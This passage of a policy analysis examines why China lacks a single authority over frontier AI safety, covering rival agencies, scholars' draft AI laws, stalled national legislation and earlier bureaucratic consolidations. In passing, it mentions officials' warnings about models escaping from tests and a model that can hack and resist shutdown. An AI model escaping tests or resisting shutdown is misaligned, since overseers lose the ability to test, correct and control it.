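- Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.
- Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.
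- Z.ai had carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released GLM-5.3 with open weights in August.

Ding and Anderson link these changes to a series of government signals, especially the proposed export ban, but do not report that any of the companies received an order. Alibaba had already kept a top model closed by April, apparently for business reasons. Z.ai acted two months before the export proposal appeared, although it had attended the summer meetings. The companies may also have wanted to make sure they could keep selling abroad if the ban took effect.

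Even so, the changes support the view that Beijing can influence frontier models without a binding rule. That influence works best on large companies before a release, but it does little about downloaded copies or small laboratories unknown to officials. The reported cuts concerned hacking, but Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong that month that models would soon be capable enough in biology to do harm as well.

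## Why is there no single authority, and who has proposed one?

A single agency with power over in-house training, open releases and testing models for weapons knowledge could close many of these gaps. China has not created one, and no published official plan proposes one. Analysts have attributed the lack of such an agency to rivalry among institutions, Xi's handling of his senior colleagues, the priority given to economic growth and the newness of the problem.

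### Rival institutions and rival leaders

Reluctance to choose among rival bodies explains China's lack of a single testing institute better than its lack of a single regulator. Singer and colleagues argue that backing CnAISDA as a network spared the government from having to "pick winners" and left the Party free to decide on regulation later. The contest to become China's national safety institute fits this account, since it ended in a coalition. But the leadership has often chosen among ministries. It gave chatbots to the CAC and the "AI+" plan to the NDRC. MOST led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews, as Sheehan recounts, but MIIT took the lead on the final rules for AI.

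Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design". It says that Xi has divided responsibility for AI among his senior colleagues since the Party Congress of October 2022, and that the agencies check one another's authority.

| Leader | Main links to AI agencies | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Cai Qi | CAC | Information control and security |
| Ding Xuexiang | MOST; formally also the NDRC | Research, planning and public finance |
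| He Lifeng | NDRC, through officials close to him | Finance and trade talks with the United States |
| Zhang Guoqing | MIIT and the agency that supervises state-owned companies | Computing infrastructure, hardware and industry |

Putting any one agency in charge of frontier safety would enlarge one leader's share of responsibility at the others' expense. The motive for the current division is unclear, because a government that gave science, finance and industry to different leaders for ordinary reasons would divide responsibility in much the same way. Xi has also concentrated authority in a related field. In 2023 the Party revived the Central Science and Technology Commission under Ding, which Sheehan describes as a consolidation of science policy.

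### Growth and novelty

Singer and colleagues find that Chinese leaders' immediate priority has been AI innovation for the sake of growth. Sheehan's timeline supports this. ChatGPT appeared just after a two-year crackdown on technology companies, and the gap with the United States alarmed Chinese leaders, who reconsidered how tightly to control the industry. The NDRC apparently received its coordinating role as part of that change. Creating a strict new regulator would have conflicted with it.

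This explanation does not fully account for the export controls proposed in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the controls would probably hamper companies training ever larger models. The Commerce Ministry justified them partly by the need to keep AI under human control. Beijing will evidently accept some commercial cost in the name of safety, although it also wants to keep valuable technology at home and has promised easier licensing for open-source exports.

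A preference for growth explains light rules better than it explains divided authority, because a government that cared only about growth could hand the whole subject to the NDRC.

China may lack a single authority partly because the problem is new. Asia Society compares the present to the early nuclear age, when governments built their institutions only after the technology had changed strategic competition. Chinese officials' public warnings about models escaping from tests date only from 2026. But newness alone does not prevent quick action, since the CAC published draft rules on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Chatbots fitted an existing system of content control, but no system covers a model that can hack, advise on pathogens and resist shutdown, so China would have to create one.

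### An older theory of divided government

"Fragmented authoritarianism", a theory of how the Chinese state makes decisions, would predict divided responsibility whatever Xi intended. The American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg laid its foundations in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy policy that included the long dispute over the Three Gorges Dam. They found that authority below the top leaders was split among bodies that needed one another's cooperation. A ministry cannot give binding orders to a ministry or province of the same rank, so officials bargain until they agree or pass the dispute upwards.

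The theory predicts that rules on frontier AI will have many signatories, that new bodies will be coalitions, and that any law taking powers from existing agencies will progress slowly. The record mostly matches these predictions. For example, the CAC alone published the April 2023 draft on generative AI, but six other agencies co-signed the final measures, which exempted in-house models.

The theory's main weakness here is its age. Lieberthal and Oksenberg studied the more collective leadership of the 1980s, and Xi has since strengthened the Party commissions, which can overrule ministries. But this reduces bargaining only on subjects a commission takes up, and no commission is publicly known to have decided who should handle a dangerous model.

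### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society's main idea is the "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know most about testing advanced models often have no power to act on the results, while the officials who have that power lack the skills to test. In China, the Shanghai laboratory has the expertise and the CAC has the authority. Asia Society adds that Chinese testers do not seem to have worked as closely inside AI companies as American testers have.

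The United States has the same problem. As of June 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI. All of them were voluntary, and CAISI had no say over releases. Its political position was also weak:

- In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, because he had worked for Anthropic.
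- In June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations.
- The White House's cyber office and the National Security Agency both wanted a leading role in judging frontier models.

An executive order that month created a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

This comparison makes it hard to attribute the division to Xi or the Party alone. Asia Society's explanation, that frontier AI cuts across fields while governments organise themselves by field, applies to both countries. However, an American developer that wants a government test knows to contact CAISI, while a Chinese developer has no equivalent contact.

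Sheehan describes a more orderly bureaucracy, in which the CAC handles regulation, the NDRC handles coordination, and both rank slightly above the other ministries. He also expects WG9, TC260's working group on AI, to become important in how China deals with frontier risks. If he is right, expertise would develop close to the CAC, which would narrow the gap between expertise and authority.

The two accounts are compatible because they address different questions. Sheehan describes AI policy as a whole, where the CAC can approve a chatbot while the NDRC promotes AI in factories. Asia Society asks who can assess a dangerous model and act on that assessment. The division of labour Sheehan describes would also work for such a model if the NDRC could settle disputes over it, but he finds it unclear how effectively the NDRC coordinates.

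### Scholars' proposals for a lead body

The clearest proposal for a single authority is the *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), from a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution. The draft, which has no official standing, would create a National AI Office responsible for the development and management of AI. Other departments, including military-related ones, would have to cooperate with the office.

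The office would lead the drafting of a "negative list" of AI products and services that need a permit. Everything else would need only a filing. The permit system would work in four steps:

1. Before it starts research on a listed product, or offers one, a developer applies for a permit. It must show that it has technical controls, an emergency mechanism and staff qualified in human supervision, among other things.
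2. The office checks the paperwork within 10 working days.
3. It approves or refuses the application within 45 days of accepting it, with a possible extension of 10 days, and must give reasons for a refusal.
4. If major or repeated security incidents follow, the office can suspend the permit, and later revoke it if the developer does not correct the problem.

The permit covers research, so a company would need one before training a listed model even if it never planned to offer the model to the public. That would close the largest gap in the CAC's present rules. Developers would also have to suspend or withdraw a product while a risk that arose during its development remained unresolved.

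The draft has weaknesses as a plan for frontier safety. In deciding what to list, the office would consider the harm a system could do if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or illegally obtained it. Those criteria do not suit a model that causes harm without outside interference. The article that creates the office does not mention testers or laboratories. It requires other departments to "closely cooperate" but does not let the office overrule them, so a dispute with the police or the military might still have to go to the Party leadership.

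A rival group of scholars published a draft in March 2024. The summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) describes penalties for violations and supervision mechanisms that give special attention to "critical AI". It mentions no new national office, so the academy's text is the main source for the idea of a single body.

Officials have asked for less. Existing agencies could run the monitoring platform that Chen Yixin, the state security minister, proposed in September 2026.

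### Where national AI legislation stands

As of December 2026, China has no comprehensive AI law, and no official draft is public. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, finds that legislative work has since moved away from a standalone law. Members of the National People's Congress have kept proposing one. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* reports that the 2025 year-end reports from the congress's committees contained no meaningful update.

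Official language became more urgent during 2026.

| Date | Source of the statement | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| March | Report of the legislature's Standing Committee | More research on AI legislation |
| May | State Council's annual plan | Faster work on comprehensive legislation for AI's "healthy development" |
| May | Standing Committee's annual plan | Research and drafting, with review if circumstances allow |
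| July | NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi | A faster legislative process for the "AI Law" |
| November | NDRC press conference | Faster work on "foundational and comprehensive" legislation |

The Standing Committee's plan is the best guide to timing, because the committee decides which bills it reviews. The 2026 plan schedules 34 bills, and none is about AI. It lists AI only among the preparatory projects, as a subject for legislation alongside online abuse and support for farming, and gives no title for the law. The plan still lets the committee take up other bills when Party decisions on matters such as national security require it.

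The legislature had not used that option for AI by its November session. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists what the session adopted, including laws on Antarctica and water but nothing on AI regulation. Lawmakers did ratify the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, so China has approved an international AI body before creating a domestic one. Chinese bills normally go through three readings, so a law before 2027 is very unlikely.

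It is also unclear who is writing the law. The Standing Committee's plan leaves the drafting to "the relevant parties" (有关方面). The NDRC made the July promise, reported by IT Home, and the November promise, reported by Caixin. In May a vice minister of justice also promised faster research on the subject, according to Huanqiu. The NDRC's statements suggest it has an important part in the work. If it is the main drafter, it will help decide how much power to give the CAC, and perhaps itself.

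Some legal scholars favor waiting before passing a unified AI law. Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same academy that produced the model law, told Legal Daily in July that China should regulate one field at a time and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe, meaning after lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work. In October, the state magazine Outlook similarly presented local AI laws as a way to explore a route to national safety rules. Courts are also filling in details, including through new Supreme People's Court guidance on disputes over AI face-swapping and voice cloning, according to a Chinese law professor's account translated in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026).

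### How Beijing has consolidated a field before

China does not need an AI law to create a lead agency. The CAC rose to power before it had a main statute. In the early 2010s so many bodies shared control of the internet that Chinese commentators compared them to nine dragons trying to manage one river. The leadership then concentrated authority in stages:

- **February 2014:** Xi took the chair of a new Party leading group on cybersecurity, with the CAC as its office.
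- **August 2014:** A State Council notice authorised the CAC to manage online content nationwide and enforce the rules.
- **November 2016:** The legislature passed the Cybersecurity Law, which made the CAC the coordinator.
- **March 2018:** The leading group became a commission, and the centre behind CNCERT/CC moved from MIIT to the commission's office.

The last step is especially relevant to frontier AI. MIIT had the technical staff and the CAC had the authority, so the leadership moved the staff to the CAC. It could move some of CAICT's testers there too.

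The National Data Administration, which took over some of the CAC's work in 2023, is a more modest precedent. Its purpose was to make better use of data in the economy, and the CAC kept its role in data security. The new agency's first director was a former deputy head of the CAC, and Sheehan suggests that this choice may have been a political compromise.

The administration's record shows that a new agency can settle little by itself. Asia Society reports that companies resisted its early attempts to list their data assets because the data was commercially valuable. A National AI Office might likewise find developers unwilling to reveal what their best models can do. Responsibility for data has also been divided again. According to The News' *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*, a new state-owned company now handles commercial operations while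 the administration makes policy.

Both cases fit Lieberthal and Oksenberg's theory, since agencies shared responsibility until the top leadership intervened. They fit Asia Society's idea of deliberate balancing less well, although a leader who could end a division but doesn't has, in a sense, chosen it. Beijing acted to secure political control in the first case and to promote growth in the second. Frontier risk has not yet led to a comparable decision. Major government reorganisations came in March 2018 and March 2023, at the start of new five-year terms, so the next regular opportunity is March 2028. Xi can act sooner, as the 2014 leading group shows.

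### Is divided responsibility a mistake?

Assessing frontier AI risk takes knowledge that no agency has in full. Health officials understand pathogens, the security services understand hacking, and MIIT knows the companies. A single authority would have to borrow or duplicate this expertise. It would also bring its existing priorities to the job. The CAC might put political content ahead of tests for dangerous abilities, and the NDRC might put growth ahead of safety. American experience with nuclear power supports this worry. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body. The National AI Office in the academy's draft would also both promote and regulate its industry.

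Several agencies also give a warning more than one route upwards, in case one of them dismisses it.

Zhi makes another argument for regulating field by field in the excerpts in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026): industries differ so much in their risks that a general law tends to become vague. This is persuasive for medical software or self-driving cars, where the danger depends on the use, but much less so for frontier models, whose dangerous abilities go with them into every sector. If each regulator looks only at its own sector, nobody has to examine the model itself.

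Divided responsibility also causes delays. Asia Society observes that when an issue touches many priorities, many institutions can claim a part in it while it remains unclear who is responsible. That may do little harm when agencies are drafting standards over several years, but it matters far more when an AI agent is spreading through networks and officials must first agree on which agency is in charge.

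A law could reduce that problem without creating a single authority. Dai Xin, a Peking University law professor interviewed alongside Zhi, wants legislation to set out who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. For frontier AI, the law could specify which agency may demand a model's test results, which may halt its training and which must warn hospitals and power companies, with a deadline for each.
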